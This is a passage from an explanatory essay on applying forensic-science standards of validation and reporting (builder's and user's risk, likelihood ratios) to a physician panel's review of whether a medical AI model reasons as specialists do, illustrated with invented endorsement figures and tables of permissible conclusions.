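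The Forensic Science Regulator distinguishes an expert's accuracy, measured by tests whose answers the testers know, from the expert's agreement with colleagues. It ranks peer review last among the alternatives to such tests. PCAST says more bluntly that experience and judgement cannot establish that a method is valid unless someone has tested it on problems with known answers.

### Builder's risk and user's risk

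Whatever rule a hospital uses, it risks rejecting the claim when it is true (builder's risk) or accepting it when it is false (user's risk). O'Keefe and O'Leary credit Balci and Sargent with this way of setting criteria. The table shows both risks for a panel of ten, using the invented endorsement rates of 90% and 75%.

| Rule for accepting the claim | Builder's risk | User's risk |
|---|---|---|
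| At least 8 of 10 independent physicians endorse | 7% | 53% |
| At least 9 of 10 independent physicians endorse | 26% | 24% |
| All 10 independent physicians endorse | 65% | 6% |
| Any of these rules, if all 10 always give the same verdict | 10% | 75% |

A stricter rule reduces user's risk only if the physicians judge at least partly independently. If 20% of models reason as specialists do, fewer than half of those accepted under the nine-of-ten rule will, even with a user's risk of 24%, because models that reason differently are four times as common.

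O'Keefe and O'Leary thought a high user's risk was acceptable for a program that configured computers, because the people who had done the job before performed rather poorly. For medical systems, they wrote, developers must show that user's risk is virtually zero. They were discussing the validity of a whole system, and a hospital could use a model safely without accepting that it reasons as specialists do. But the same standard seems right if the hospital plans to rely on that claim for patients unlike any on whom it has tested the model.

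### Wording the conclusion

Forensic guidance is a good model for reporting a panel's result. ENFSI states that the value of a finding can't be assessed without an alternative explanation to compare it with. The Forensic Science Regulator asks experts to report how much more probable their observations would be under one explanation than under another, and to make clear that this doesn't show which explanation is more likely to be true. That also depends on the other evidence.

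The Regulator recommends giving ratios below 10 to one significant figure, even when the data are good. By that rule, the 1.2 in the example becomes 1. If the probabilities come only from an expert's experience, the report should say so and describe the strength of the evidence in words.

For the invented figures, a hospital could write:

Physicians who did not know where the traces came from endorsed 54 of 60 traces from human specialists and 45 of 60 traces attached to a one-rule program. One physician endorsed the model's trace for this patient. Her endorsement is only slightly more probable if the model uses the findings as most specialists do than if it follows a rule like the program's, so it gives little help in deciding between the two.

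Other results support different statements:

| Result | What the hospital can write | What it can't write |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of ten physicians endorse, with no control traces | "Nine of ten physicians said they would think about this case as the trace does." | "The model probably reasons as physicians do." |
| Physicians endorse human and one-rule traces equally often | "This review could not distinguish the two processes." | "The model passed a test of human-like reasoning." |
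| Kappa among the physicians is 0.9 | "The physicians judged the traces consistently." | "The physicians were right about how the model reached its answers." |
| The panel's verdicts have a ratio of 8, after a correction for correlation | "These verdicts are about eight times as probable if the model uses the findings as specialists do than if it follows the one-rule program." | "The model is eight times as likely to reason as specialists do as not to." |
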